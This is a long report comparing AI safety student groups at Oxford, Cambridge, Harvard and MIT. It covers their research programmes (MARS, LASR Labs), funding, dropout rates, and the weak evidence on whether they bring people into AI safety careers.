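Mentors make the final decision on whom to take, and CAISH encourages them to withdraw if they don't find anyone they are excited to work with. This makes mentors less likely to neglect their teams, but applicants have to choose a project from its description. LASR Labs admits people first and lets them choose a project after a week of looking at the options.

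Each round of MARS begins with a week in person, and then the teams work remotely. In January 2025 CAISH provided accommodation and meals in Cambridge and up to £100 for participants' travel. Mentors could claim £400. Teams then met their mentor every week and expected to spend 8 to 15 hours or more per person, depending on the project. CAISH's research managers also met the teams, and CAISH organised optional working sessions for people in Cambridge, Oxford and London.

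CAISH said the week in person was the main difference between MARS and SPAR, a similar mentoring programme for AI safety research. Mentors and participants had mostly liked the week and thought it gave projects momentum. This is plausible, because part-time volunteers who have never met their team can easily stop replying when exams or work deadlines come up.

For the third round, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub offered mentors $30 an hour for about ten hours in the first week and for weekly meetings afterwards. If the meetings lasted an hour, a mentor would have spent about 21 hours on a project by late September and earned roughly $630. That is nearly twice as much supervision as in the 12-hour Labs example, mostly because of the first week. In a team of four, it is just over five hours per participant.

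Few established researchers would mentor for the money. But CAISH also invited "up-and-coming mentors" who could show that they would lead a project well, and the pay may matter more to them. Admitting less experienced mentors is another way to deal with the shortage, though participants may get weaker guidance. CAISH had found that a project's success depended heavily on the mentor's dedication and a clear plan.

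### MARS V

By 2026 CAISH had changed "Students" in the programme's name to "Researchers" and was advertising the fifth round, MARS V, well beyond Cambridge. CAISH planned more than 20 projects for the round. One would test whether a language model can predict facts about its own internal structure, such as the layer in which a particular neuron appears. Another would use category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, to describe how agents reason about one another.

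The programme was also open to non-technical students. In an invitation to economics students at Columbia University, CAISH described a project with Kevin Wei of RAND, a research institute, on what kinds of penalty might deter an AI agent. Clarissa Koh Cai Lin of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wanted people to work out which promises about AI, such as commitments to report incidents, outsiders could check with existing tools.

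Participants receive no pay, but CAISH planned to cover their flights, visas, accommodation and meals for the week in person. Each team would also get a research manager and at least $2,000 for computing, and technical teams would get a subscription to Anthropic's Claude, according to a listing in the Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *MARS V* (2026). The schedule was two to four weeks of preparation, the week in person in July, and then eight to ten weeks of remote work. A sixth round was due in December 2026.

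CAISH gave two different locations for the July week. On 23 April the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (2026) told mathematics students at Oxford that the week would take place in Oxford. But in an invitation to computer science students at Purdue University in Indiana, on a page last updated on 29 April, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (2026) gave the location as Cambridge.

Oxford is more likely, because an organiser could easily write "Cambridge" out of habit or copy it from an earlier round, but would be unlikely to point out the conflict with CAISH's name by mistake. Both notices may also have been right, since the listing gave two possible weeks, 13 to 19 July and 20 to 26 July, and CAISH may have planned one in each city. There is no known account of where the participants met.

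### How much research could each participant do?

The programmes differ most in the time they require. The table assumes a 40-hour week for full-time work, including the week in person at the start of MARS.

| Programme | Schedule | Hours per participant |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford student group's Labs | 8 weeks at about 5 hours | about 40 |
| MARS V | 1 full-time week, then 8 to 10 weeks at 8 to 15 hours | about 104 to 190 |
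| LASR Labs, winter 2027 | 13 full-time weeks | about 520 |

A participant in LASR Labs therefore works roughly three to five times as many hours as one in MARS, not counting the preparation for MARS or any weeks above 15 hours. A team of four has about 2,080 hours in total at LASR Labs and between 416 and 760 on MARS. A full-time team can also respond to a failed experiment the next morning, while a part-time team may not get back to it until the following week.

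LASR Labs is the better choice for someone who can spend three months in London and needs a technical paper to apply for research jobs. It expects more experience, and it pays enough that participants may not need savings. It suits people who are open to several subjects and like working closely in a team, since they accept a place before they know their project or teammates.

MARS fits around a degree or a job. It suits people who already know which question or mentor interests them, and people who want to work on policy or law, which LASR Labs does not cover. An undergraduate who is unsure about research can also try it without giving up a term or a salary. But each project has to be small enough for a few people to finish in their spare time, and a team that chooses something too ambitious has little time to recover.

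## How did the Oxford and Cambridge groups compare with those at Harvard and MIT?

Oxford's group came first, in January 2022. The Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) started that spring and Cambridge's group (CAISH) in September, and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) grew quickly that autumn. All four used the AGISF curriculum and received money from Open Philanthropy. But the Harvard and MIT groups ran many of their programmes together and soon shared a support organisation, while the Oxford and Cambridge groups developed largely separately.

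MIT's starting date is the least certain. MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) gives only the year 2022 in *About MAIA*. By the middle of that year, MIT had a club called AI Safety at MIT, which *AI safety university groups* listed beside the university's EA society. The Georgia Tech organiser who compiled the list suggested that people with few interested students at their own universities might help this club instead, so it was probably short of organisers. MAIA may have replaced the club, or it may have been the same club under a new name.

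### Harvard's first semester

Alexander "Xander" Davies, a Harvard undergraduate, founded HAIST after he began doing machine learning research and came across arguments that powerful AI systems might endanger humanity. He told The Harvard Crimson in 2023 that he wanted to create the intellectual community he had lacked when he first became interested in the subject.

The group had a head start because organisers at Harvard had just spent a semester telling students about existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future. They had handed out copies of *The Precipice*, a book on the subject by the philosopher Toby Ord, and had run reading groups and weekly dinners. Davies and his colleagues then individually emailed people they knew were interested in AI safety and followed up with each of them, and nearly all of them joined.

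Members met for dinner on Mondays from 5:30 to 7:30 pm. They spent about half of each meeting silently reading a paper, usually on printed copies, and then discussed it, so nobody had to prepare and everyone had done the reading before the discussion. Topics included how to interpret transformers and how to get an AI system to report what it knows. Davies also reminded most members before most meetings, booked a nice room and made sure the food was good. He suspected that these details accounted for a fair amount of the group's success.

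HAIST admitted people who were considering a career in alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making systems pursue the aims their designers intend. Davies recommended a similar filter to other universities, even if it left them with only about five members. The filter selected for seriousness rather than knowledge, so members arrived with different backgrounds, which had been a problem for Cambridge's old discussion group. Davies thought this mattered little at Harvard because well-chosen papers were useful to everyone and members learnt by explaining things to one another. It probably helped that a few members already knew the field well enough to choose the papers. By the summer the group had more than 15 active members.

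The organisers gave the earlier outreach much of the credit, which complicates the case for separate groups. HAIST's website and meetings focused on research, with little general talk of extinction. But most of its first members had read *The Precipice*, taken AGISF or completed the Arete Fellowship, an introductory EA course that shares its name with Oxford's. Harvard's EA society also kept working on AI, and in mid-2022 it wanted another full-time organiser for that work. HAIST's first semester therefore shows that a separate group can do well with people whom EA and existential-risk programmes have already found, but it provides little evidence about whether such a group can manage without those programmes.

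### The expansion of autumn 2022

The next term is a better test. The Harvard and MIT organisers advertised through the mailing lists, course websites and Slack channels of advanced computer science and mathematics classes, and asked well-connected students to message their friends. They presented alignment mainly as an interesting technical problem. According to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, more than 230 people applied for the introductory course at the two universities, and about 130 enrolled in 13 weekly groups.

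Most of these people can't have come from the small circle that Davies had emailed in the spring. By then, EA contributed mainly by supplying organisers, such as Kuhan Jeyapragasan from Stanford's EA group, much as EA Oxford had supplied Julia Karbing.

About 60 of the 130 participants at Harvard and MIT, or 46 per cent, were still attending when the organisers wrote their report near the end of term. In EA Cambridge's 2021 online course, 71 per cent had attended at least three-quarters of their discussions. The two measures differ, but the gap is surprising because the American groups met in person, served food and set no homework. One reader of the report noted that the 13 groups had about ten people each, and wondered whether this had contributed. AGISF recommended four to six. The American course was also longer, with ten two-hour meetings instead of seven 90-minute ones, and it ran during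 term, when students had other work.

Another explanation, from the organisers, was that the technical material came too late. Many participants said their favourite part was recent research on interpretability, which came in the seventh and eighth weeks, after a lot of people had left. The organisers planned to move the technical material earlier.

That might have a drawback. One of them commented below the report that any course on AI attracts people who are excited about the technology and don't much care about safety. AGISF begins with several weeks on safety, so these people can drop out before they learn anything that would help them make AI more capable. On this view, some of the dropout was useful, and a course that started with the most enjoyable technical work would keep more of these people.

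The organisers tested their readings unusually carefully. Some groups met early in the week, and if they got little out of a text, the organisers tried to replace it before the other groups met. Sometimes the organisers deliberately gave groups different readings. All but one of the facilitators had done research on the subject they were teaching, and most were doctoral students. The organisers had recruited most of the facilitators over the summer.

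Two smaller groups on AI governance kept 14 of their 15 participants. The reader who had asked about group size suspected that these participants were already committed to the subject, which seems likely given how few there were.

### Research and retreats

HAIST and MAIA also paired 20 students with research mentors. One organiser guessed there were six to ten projects, with one to three students each, and that almost none of the students had done research before. The programme started only in late October, so most students did little research that term.

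Mentors disagreed about how much of the projects' value came from the results and how much from the training. The organiser thought it was mostly training, and had told students that some projects probably wouldn't help alignment at all. The exceptions were a few projects in which the student was in effect a research assistant on the mentor's existing work.

The programme also attracted many people who cared more about AI than about safety. Oxford had tried to avoid this by having students take AGISF before they joined Labs. Davies had similarly planned to limit HAIST's skills training to people who had finished an introductory course.

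An organiser at the University of Southern California asked whether students could lead projects with an hour or less of senior advice each week. The reply was that an hour a week with a group "sounds like plenty", which is close to what Oxford had reported about Labs. But students with no mentor would get little from projects they had thought up themselves, and a frustrating project might put them off the field. For such a group, the Harvard organiser recommended teaching machine learning instead, because it was almost as valuable and much easier to do well.

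The two groups also held a pair of retreats, attended by 85 different people. Guests came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Open Philanthropy. Several participants at each retreat said they were now significantly more likely to work in alignment or a related field, though people often feel this way just after a good retreat. CAISH later ran similar residential workshops, but there are no known attendance figures for them.

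More than a dozen organisers each gave over ten hours a week to the groups, and several worked on them more or less full-time. They still thought they had divided the work badly, with people sometimes unsure who was doing what. They also regretted putting so much effort into beginners. Most full members were too busy for the research programme and not qualified to lead an introductory group, so they had little to do apart from weekly meetings and the retreats.

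### Why did more people drop out at MIT?

Dropout was significantly higher at MIT than at Harvard. If that was true of the introductory course as well as the other programmes, the combined figure of 46 per cent makes retention look better than it was at MIT and worse than it was at Harvard.

The organisers were still trying to work out why. MIT's programmes had started later in the term, and fewer people had joined with their friends. HAIST held almost all its meetings in its office, while MAIA moved between classrooms. The organisers also wondered whether MIT students disliked reading groups. MAIA had also neglected meetings for people who already knew the basics until late in the term, so newcomers had less of a community to join.

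Comparing Harvard with MIT is fairer than comparing either with Oxford, because the two universities are close together and their groups ran in the same term with many of the same organisers and the same curriculum. The comparison still can't separate these causes, because they all applied at once. The idea that MIT students dislike reading groups looks the weakest in hindsight, since MAIA still uses one as its main introduction to the field.

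Open Philanthropy gave the Centre for Effective Altruism $250,000 to refurbish a temporary office for HAIST and rent it for one year. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism*, an online copy of the grant record, dates the award to August 2022. The award was more than 20 times the size of the grant to Catherine Brewer for the OxAI Safety Hub. Like the Cambridge research programme that Cambridge Effective Altruism hosted, HAIST relied on an EA body to receive its money.

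### The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative

In December 2022 four organisers, including Davies and Jeyapragasan, announced the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), named partly after Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard and MIT are. According to *Announcing the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*, it would support research, outreach and infrastructure such as offices in the Boston area, and it was hiring full-time staff. Its first bootcamp, held that winter, used Redwood Research's MLAB curriculum, as did CAISH's first bootcamp in January 2023.

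CBAI took over receiving grants. Open Philanthropy gave it $151,678 to lease HAIST's office and $550,000 for education and outreach at Harvard. In December 2023, CBAI received $612,470 for MAIA's running costs and office space, according to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*. Good Ventures lists another $1,170,000 for the two groups in October 2024. With the money for HAIST's first office, these grants total about $2.7 million. That excludes $387,741 for CBAI's wider outreach and courses, which also included some support for the groups (Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative AI Safety Field Building*).

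CAISH probably received about $590,000 from the same funder and benefited from Meridian's three-year grant, which Open Philanthropy later put at about $957,000. The known grants to Oxford's student groups total only about $42,000, including the $30,520 that Longterm Wiki records for OAISI's use of a shared office. So Cambridge was much closer to the American groups in funding than Oxford was. OAISI must have had other income, though, because it has housed bootcamp participants for free and hired staff.

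England had no single equivalent of CBAI. CAISH had support from Meridian. Karbing's AI Safety Hub at first offered advice to people starting groups anywhere. After it moved to London with Labs, Oxford's students had no local organisation of this kind supporting them, and OAISI had to hire and raise money for itself.

### The American groups since 2023

By March 2023 HAIST had 35 members from Harvard and MIT and about 50 other students on its introductory course, according to The Harvard Crimson. Within the next year it changed its name to the AI Safety Student Team (AISST). In March 2024 Harvard Magazine's *Strategic Planning* (2024), a profile of the chess player Naomi Bashkansky, called her a member of AISST. The group has given no known reason for the change, and its web address still uses the old initials.

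AISST has become less purely technical. Davies had wanted to encourage undergraduates to pursue technical careers. But the *Open House Handout* (2025) from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, describes a community of "technical, law, and policy students". According to Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy gave $140,000 in May 2025 for a three-day conference on artificial general intelligence that AISST members would run with the center.

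For spring 2026 the AI Safety Student Team (AISST) offered separate eight-week courses on technical research and on policy. AI Safety Student Team's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* requires basic knowledge of machine learning and does not cover governance. The policy course covers questions such as export controls on chips, legal liability and competition with China (AI Safety Student Team's *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship*). AISST says it has had more than 100 applicants for each course and accepted about half. The figure for the technical course may be out of date, because the same page lists no past rounds after autumn 2023.

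MAIA's introductory course this autumn also lasts eight weeks, with no work between meetings. MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* describes groups of about ten, the size one reader questioned in 2022, but each group now has two facilitators. Members can use MAIA's office at any hour. MAIA accepts people from outside MIT if they live in the Boston area, and asks them to have finished the course or have equivalent experience.

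MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) claims more than 300 active members and more than 1,300 people on its Slack, but MIT's directory of student groups listed 127 members in June 2026. People may take part without registering, particularly if they aren't at MIT, or MAIA may count people on its courses as members. The directory's figure is safer for formal membership, and neither figure measures weekly attendance.

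MAIA also counts 43 papers by members and alumni. The AI Safety Student Team (2024) reported in *AISST's 2024 Summer in Research* that its members had produced more than 24 papers and governance works since the start of June that year. One described a way to make language models stop before they produce harmful answers, and another argued that auditors need to see inside an AI system to judge its safety.

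These lists are impressive, but they measure something different from the papers of Labs and MARS. AISST's members did much of the work with researchers elsewhere, and some were doctoral students or postdocs who would have published anyway. The list also includes three papers on uncertainty in medical imaging. It is good evidence that the group had capable researchers, but weaker evidence that the group caused their research.

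When describing MAIA in 2022, its organisers put the technical puzzle first. MAIA now calls itself a club "for people worried about human extinction due to AI", although newcomers to its course need only curiosity. Perhaps students no longer need such a gentle introduction, since many more of them have heard the argument that AI could cause extinction.

CBAI has moved towards running research itself, as AI Safety Hub had done with Labs. It offered a nine-week fellowship in summer 2026 with a $10,000 stipend and free housing for people from outside the area, according to *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)*. CBAI's *Research Manager, AI Safety* reports that its first summer intake produced papers at NeurIPS and ICLR, and that some fellows joined Redwood Research and Goodfire, an interpretability company. CBAI is still the parent organisation of both student groups.

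### The four groups side by side

The table describes each group in its first year or so, except where it gives a later date.

| | Oxford | Cambridge | Harvard | MIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Student AI society | None known; ties to EA Cambridge | None known; EA body received its office grant | None known; worked jointly with Harvard |
| Pitch | AI, without EA or longtermism | Unknown | An interesting technical problem | Same as Harvard |
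| Facilitators | Unknown | Unknown | Nearly all researchers | Nearly all researchers |
| Premises | No office known until 2025 | Shared office by 2023 | Own office from autumn 2022 | Classrooms; office planned for 2023 |
| Staff | Some full-time help from graduates | One full-time organiser | Several nearly full-time; pay unclear | Shared with Harvard |
| Research | Team with one supervisor | Students with experienced supervisors | One to three students with a mentor | Joint programme with Harvard |
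| Support organisation | AI Safety Hub | Meridian | CBAI | CBAI |

The American groups look larger and more troubled than the English ones partly because the American organisers published more, including dropout figures and a list of mistakes after a single term. Oxford's organisers never reported how many people finished AGISF, and there is no known founders' account from CAISH. Oxford may have lost as many participants, and CAISH may have had equally well-qualified facilitators.

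The difference in size is also smaller than it first appears. The 130 people who enrolled in autumn 2022 came from both Harvard and MIT, an average of 65 each. Oxford had 65 sign-ups for AGISF that year.

The groups also differed in ways that don't depend on which of them wrote more. Oxford started inside a general AI society and advertised to its audience, which brought in strangers sooner. Harvard started with a small circle of people who were already considering alignment careers, so it had committed members at once. Harvard and MIT also had far more money than Oxford, and they could pool it easily because they are two miles apart. Pooling money is much harder for Oxford and Cambridge.

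Their research programmes also differed. Labs put several students under each supervisor to save time. The Harvard and MIT groups also expected to run short of mentors, but had begun with smaller projects, perhaps because many doctoral students and researchers were already helping.

The introductory programmes have since become more alike. OAISI, like HAIST, came to have participants read during the meeting, and both OAISI and MAIA now run bootcamps based on ARENA. The programmes still differ most clearly in where they start. AISST expects people on its technical course to understand machine learning already, while OAISI has started its participants on general questions about AI risk.

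## Did the groups bring more people into AI safety research?

The groups probably brought more people into AI safety research, but nobody has measured how many. Some people from the Oxford and Cambridge groups now work in AI safety, and some of them would be doing so even if the groups had never existed. A group's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which evaluators call the counterfactual effect.

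Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist new to the field, set a strict test in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*. Under this test, a programme adds a researcher only if that person would not have got the job without it and the employer would not have found someone equally good. Suppose an Oxford student takes a course and then joins a safety team. If the student was going to apply anyway, the course made no difference. If the course changed the student's plans, but the team would otherwise have hired an equally good candidate, the team is no better off.

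Thomas-Walters checked 17 programmes, including LASR Labs and MARS, and found that none had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. The evidence on Oxford and Cambridge is therefore weak, though its quality varies.

### Two students at Redwood's bootcamp

The best and oldest evidence is the Oxford organisers' report that at least two people at Redwood Research's 2022 bootcamp had first encountered AI safety at the group's events that spring. This is useful because they went from knowing nothing about the field to attending a technical course within months, which left little time for them to discover it some other way.

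That is still only two people, from nine talks that drew at least 265 attendances in total (many probably by the same people). The organisers didn't name the two, and it is unclear whether either took a job in the field. Without them, Redwood would presumably have given their places to other applicants. They might also have found AI safety on their own the following winter, when ChatGPT made the subject hard to avoid at a university. In that case the Oxford group only got them started some months earlier, which is worth something, but much less than adding a new researcher.

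### The 90 per cent figure

LASR Labs says in its current advertisement that 90 per cent of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, a far more impressive number. Some joined the UK's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, the EU's AI Act office, Coefficient Giving or a team at OpenAI that tests models for dangerous capabilities.

LASR Labs doesn't give the number of alumni or explain how it counted them, and Thomas-Walters found the percentage only in recruitment posts. Even a careful count wouldn't show the programme's effect, because LASR Labs selects skilled people who already want to join a safety team. In an intake of 16, for example, 14 people might later work in the field. The programme added four people if ten of the 14 would have got there anyway, but only one if 13 would have, and LASR Labs could advertise the same percentage in both cases.

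In a survey by MATS, the mentoring programme formerly called SERI MATS, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argued that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. This may also be true of the 22 unpaid participants in 2023.

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that his programme mainly tries to get talented people into safety careers sooner. Another reader pointed out that a selective programme saves employers some of the work of finding good candidates. LASR Labs could reasonably claim both benefits, since its participants leave with a paper and a supervisor who knows their work. A chemist with a doctorate but no experience in safety research probably gets a first safety job faster this way. That is a good reason to run the programme, but it doesn't mean that nine in ten alumni have safety careers because of it.

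Oxford's student group is only indirectly responsible for most of the programme's effect, whatever its size, because a separate organisation has run the programme since 2023.

### Where did the organisers and members go?

A few people's later careers are easy to trace. Of the organisers, Catherine Brewer went to Open Philanthropy, Nick Marsh to the AI Futures Project and Sambhav Maheshwari to IAPS. Felix Hofstätter, almost certainly a participant in the 2023 deception project, works at Apollo Research.

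Three of these four were organisers, and few people would run an AI safety group unless they already cared about the subject. Arjun Khandelwal, who served on OAISI's committee as a first-year undergraduate, had worked before Oxford as a contractor for METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, according to OAISI's *Current members*. If he had worked there after Oxford instead, the job could easily have been mistaken for a success of the group.

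Running a group may still have helped the organisers by giving them contacts and something to show employers. Hofstätter's case is more informative because he joined as a participant and later supervised a team. But these people have public profiles, and someone who tried AI safety at Cambridge and then went into another career is much harder to find.

### How could anyone find out?

In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024), Arb Research estimated the effect of the camp, a research programme that began in 2018. It counted only people who had moved into AI safety because of the camp, leaving out those who thought they were already heading there. On the most cautious assumption, that nobody who skipped the survey had made such a move, the camp had brought four of its 249 participants into the field, or 1.6 per cent. Arb Research thought 5 to 10 per cent was more realistic, with 70 per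 cent confidence. The camp and LASR Labs are too different to compare directly, but the gap between these figures and LASR Labs' 90 per cent suggests how much the result depends on the question asked.

Thomas-Walters recommends comparing applicants who only just got in with applicants who only just missed. The two sets should be about equally good, so if more of those who got in work full-time on AI safety 18 months later, the programme is probably the reason. An evaluator could find most of the outcomes on LinkedIn. But LASR Labs takes only 12 to 16 people at a time, so several programmes would have to combine their data.

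MARS would be harder to study this way than LASR Labs, because each mentor chooses their own team and there is no single cut-off. CAISH's first bootcamp might have been a good one to study. It turned away about 100 applicants, and more than three years have passed, long enough for careers to develop. No one appears to have followed up with the rejected applicants.

Someone who had worked with ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, objected that a course for 15 people exists mostly for the best three. The organisers would learn nothing about those three from a comparison at the cut-off. In reply to a similar objection, Thomas-Walters said that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to get safety jobs without help. This is a good answer for LASR Labs, whose applicants have already decided to enter the field. It is weaker for a student group's introductory talks, where the most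 able attendee may never have considered AI safety and may be about to accept a job elsewhere.

### A cost-effectiveness model from 2023

The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) tried to quantify the benefits of such programs in "quality-adjusted research years". The Center is an American non-profit. One such year is a year of full-time work by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). Work by more capable researchers or on more relevant topics counts for more, and work done further in the future counts for less.

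The simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work for 58 years, which gives an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years per student. Without the programme, they would have worked on topics irrelevant to safety, which count as zero research years. The programme therefore adds 11.6 research years, or 58 per million dollars.

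In its actual estimates, the Center also accounted for the chances of getting a doctoral place and a research job, differences in ability and topic, changes in productivity with age, and the chance of leaving AI altogether. It invented a typical student group based on those at Harvard, MIT and Stanford.

| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
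| An exceptional scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| An exceptional doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for school pupils | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The student group did well partly because some of its members were doctoral students, who would produce research soon. The Center valued research a year from now at 20 per cent less than research today, because it thought that new fields grow fast and the first people in them have the most influence. The group came first among the four student programmes at a very high discount rate and joint last at a very low one. Its gain was about 980 research years before the adjustments for timing, productivity and people leaving AI, and 50 after them.

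The Center acknowledged that most of the inputs were guesses made "following a short moment of thought". The answer could change a thousandfold depending on which of two plausible opinions about the importance of research topics was used. The Center also had to assume what students would have done without each programme, which is what an evaluation needs to find out.

The hypothetical group in the model is also quite different from Oxford's. Its budget is about 30 times the grant that Brewer received for the OxAI Safety Hub. The model covers only technical research, so it wouldn't count Brewer's own move into AI governance. It is evidence of what funders and organisers hoped for in 2023, but it doesn't measure whether they achieved it.

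### What organisers and Kairos have reported since

In 2024, organisers from 13 university groups shared their views in an online meeting, in written retrospectives from seven universities, and at the workshop where they disagreed about keeping their distance from EA. They weren't sure that student groups should run research projects. Seven people at the workshop thought projects were a good next step after an introductory course, and five didn't. Groups that had run their own projects had at best mixed success, and organisers generally preferred to send members to outside programmes such as MARS.

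The organisers were more confident about selection. Nine of the eleven who voted on the question thought groups should accept fewer than half the applicants to their introductory courses. Being selective may well improve discussions, but it also makes participants' later careers harder to interpret, for the same reason as at LASR Labs. The organisers called their conclusions rough early guesses, and they were judging how to run a group, not measuring what its members went on to do.

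The following year an organiser at the University of Chicago argued that a first research project could make a very inexperienced student employable in AI safety about a year sooner. An organiser at Georgia Tech replied that fewer than 5 per cent of the new undergraduates who came forward for research there had no previous exposure to AI safety. If the same is true at Oxford and Cambridge, most beginners on student projects had already encountered the field elsewhere.

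The most recent attempt to count careers is by Kairos (2026), which supports AI safety groups at universities and runs SPAR, a mentoring programme similar to MARS. Kairos had an AI agent search for past participants, checked the results by hand, and found about 80 people in full-time roles at what it considers core AI safety organisations. It attributes a large fraction of these careers mainly to its own work, citing surveys from before and after its programmes and the fact that many of the people had taken part in no other AI safety programme.

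Checking for the absence of other programmes is sensible, and resembles Oxford's evidence about its two students. But people can also enter the field through reading or friends, and Kairos has no comparison group. It published no breakdown by university, so readers cannot tell whether any of the 80 came from Oxford or Cambridge. Kairos calls the total a conservative estimate, but it is fairly small for an organisation whose SPAR programme expected to accept well over 500 people in its latest round.

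Coefficient Giving was confident enough to award Kairos $50 million for the next two years. According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has also investigated MATS's impact in detail but has not published the results. It is not known to have published an evaluation of the groups at Oxford or Cambridge.

### Does the field still need more researchers?

A successful recruit adds more when qualified applicants are scarce. In early 2022 most applicants to Redwood Research and Anthropic were underqualified, so a well-trained newcomer had a fair chance of filling a job that would otherwise have stayed empty or gone to someone less qualified. That is less likely now. Thomas-Walters cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research programmes in 2026.

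*AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* (Clay, 2025) argues that most programmes select and train researchers even though other roles, such as advocacy and running organisations, are more neglected. Kairos reached a similar view in April 2026. However, someone whom employers regularly ask for candidates says they often have fewer names to offer than they would like, so there are still gaps for people who combine skill with a good knowledge of the field. The bootcamp stream that OAISI dropped in 2026 would have addressed the newer shortage.

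### Could the training speed up AI?

Someone who learns to build a transformer at ARBOx can use the skill at any AI company. Even people who stay in safety may help make AI more powerful. Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that technical safety work inside AI companies also speeds up progress in general. He thought the benefits outweighed this risk in many cases, but he was uneasy about relying on that argument from day to day.

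There is no evidence that many alumni of the Oxford and Cambridge groups have gone into ordinary AI development, but nobody has published a count. Both the 2022 Labs and ARBOx expected applicants to already know something about AI safety. This probably discouraged some people with no interest in the subject, though an ambitious student can learn the arguments without caring about them.

Counting jobs wouldn't show whether the groups helped AI safety. Kidd mentioned that people in the field seriously disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback has been good or bad for safety, and OAISI suggested an introduction to this method to its 2026 bootcamp participants. Any harm also depends on what students would have done without the groups. If a student would have joined an AI company and learnt the same skills there anyway, the bootcamp made little difference.

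### Pressure on new members

The best-known complaint about student recruitment comes from Columbia's EA society, not from Oxford or Cambridge. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, the society's former president describes going to a conference and a retreat in California three months after he got involved. Nearly everyone he met told him that AI safety was the most important cause. He knew too little to argue, so he nodded, and by the end he agreed with them. Several months later, after reading criticisms of EA, he felt he had been "duped".

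He thinks retreats work this way because newcomers hear confident claims for days and have no time to check them. Disagreeing with the organisers is also uncomfortable when everyone else seems to be friends. Back at Columbia, people accepted his concern about AI without question but expected him to justify his later doubts.

William MacAskill replied that he had felt similar social pressure. He added that a local group can count new AI safety researchers much more easily than it can count people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. A group that took its career numbers too seriously might therefore start to recruit in the way the Columbia president disliked.

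The president also suspected that he had exaggerated the influence of discussion leaders, since most people who stayed in his society already held compatible views when they arrived. If he was right, the recruitment looks less manipulative, but the society also changed fewer minds. An AI safety group can't easily claim both that it greatly increases the number of researchers and that it only finds people who already agree with it.

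CAISH's residential weekends share some features with the retreat he described, including a setting away from home and guests who work in the field. There is no known complaint of pressure at CAISH or OAISI, and for its 2025 fellowship OAISI invited people who wanted to evaluate the case for working on AI risk. But a newcomer who felt out of place might have left without writing about it.

### Dependence on one funder and on a few people

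The evidence for dependence on one funder is much stronger. Open Philanthropy paid for most of the known work at both universities. In July 2025 it announced that it was passing its funding for AI safety university groups to Kairos. Student organisers now apply to Kairos, but the money still comes largely from Open Philanthropy. It includes the new $50 million and an earlier $886,285 grant, *Kairos Project AI safety university group support*.

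The groups' reliance on Coefficient Giving makes it harder to learn from mistakes. If Coefficient Giving misjudges what student groups achieve, hardly anyone else has both the information to notice and the money to act differently. However, few other funders were willing to pay, and neither group is known to have suffered from a sudden loss of support. Kidd argued that Coefficient Giving's staff may understand AI safety programmes better than an outside evaluator would. Other readers of the audit wanted Coefficient Giving to publish its assessments so that people could check them.

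Groups also lose knowledge when organisers leave. The organisers from 13 groups said succession was a significant challenge, and the Oxford and Cambridge groups have both had trouble with it. Oxford's founders withdrew the fuller account of their reasoning, and CAISH had to search publicly for a new leader in 2023. Paid staff can help retain knowledge only if they stay, but CAISH's initial contracts in 2025 were short.

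This turnover makes a group harder to evaluate as well as to run. Eighteen months after an Oxford bootcamp, the people who chose the participants may have graduated, and nobody else may remember who nearly got in. OAISI would need to have kept the scores and to have a legal basis for using them in a study. Thomas-Walters suggests asking for permission with a tick box on the application form, so that a later committee could make the comparison without having met the applicants.
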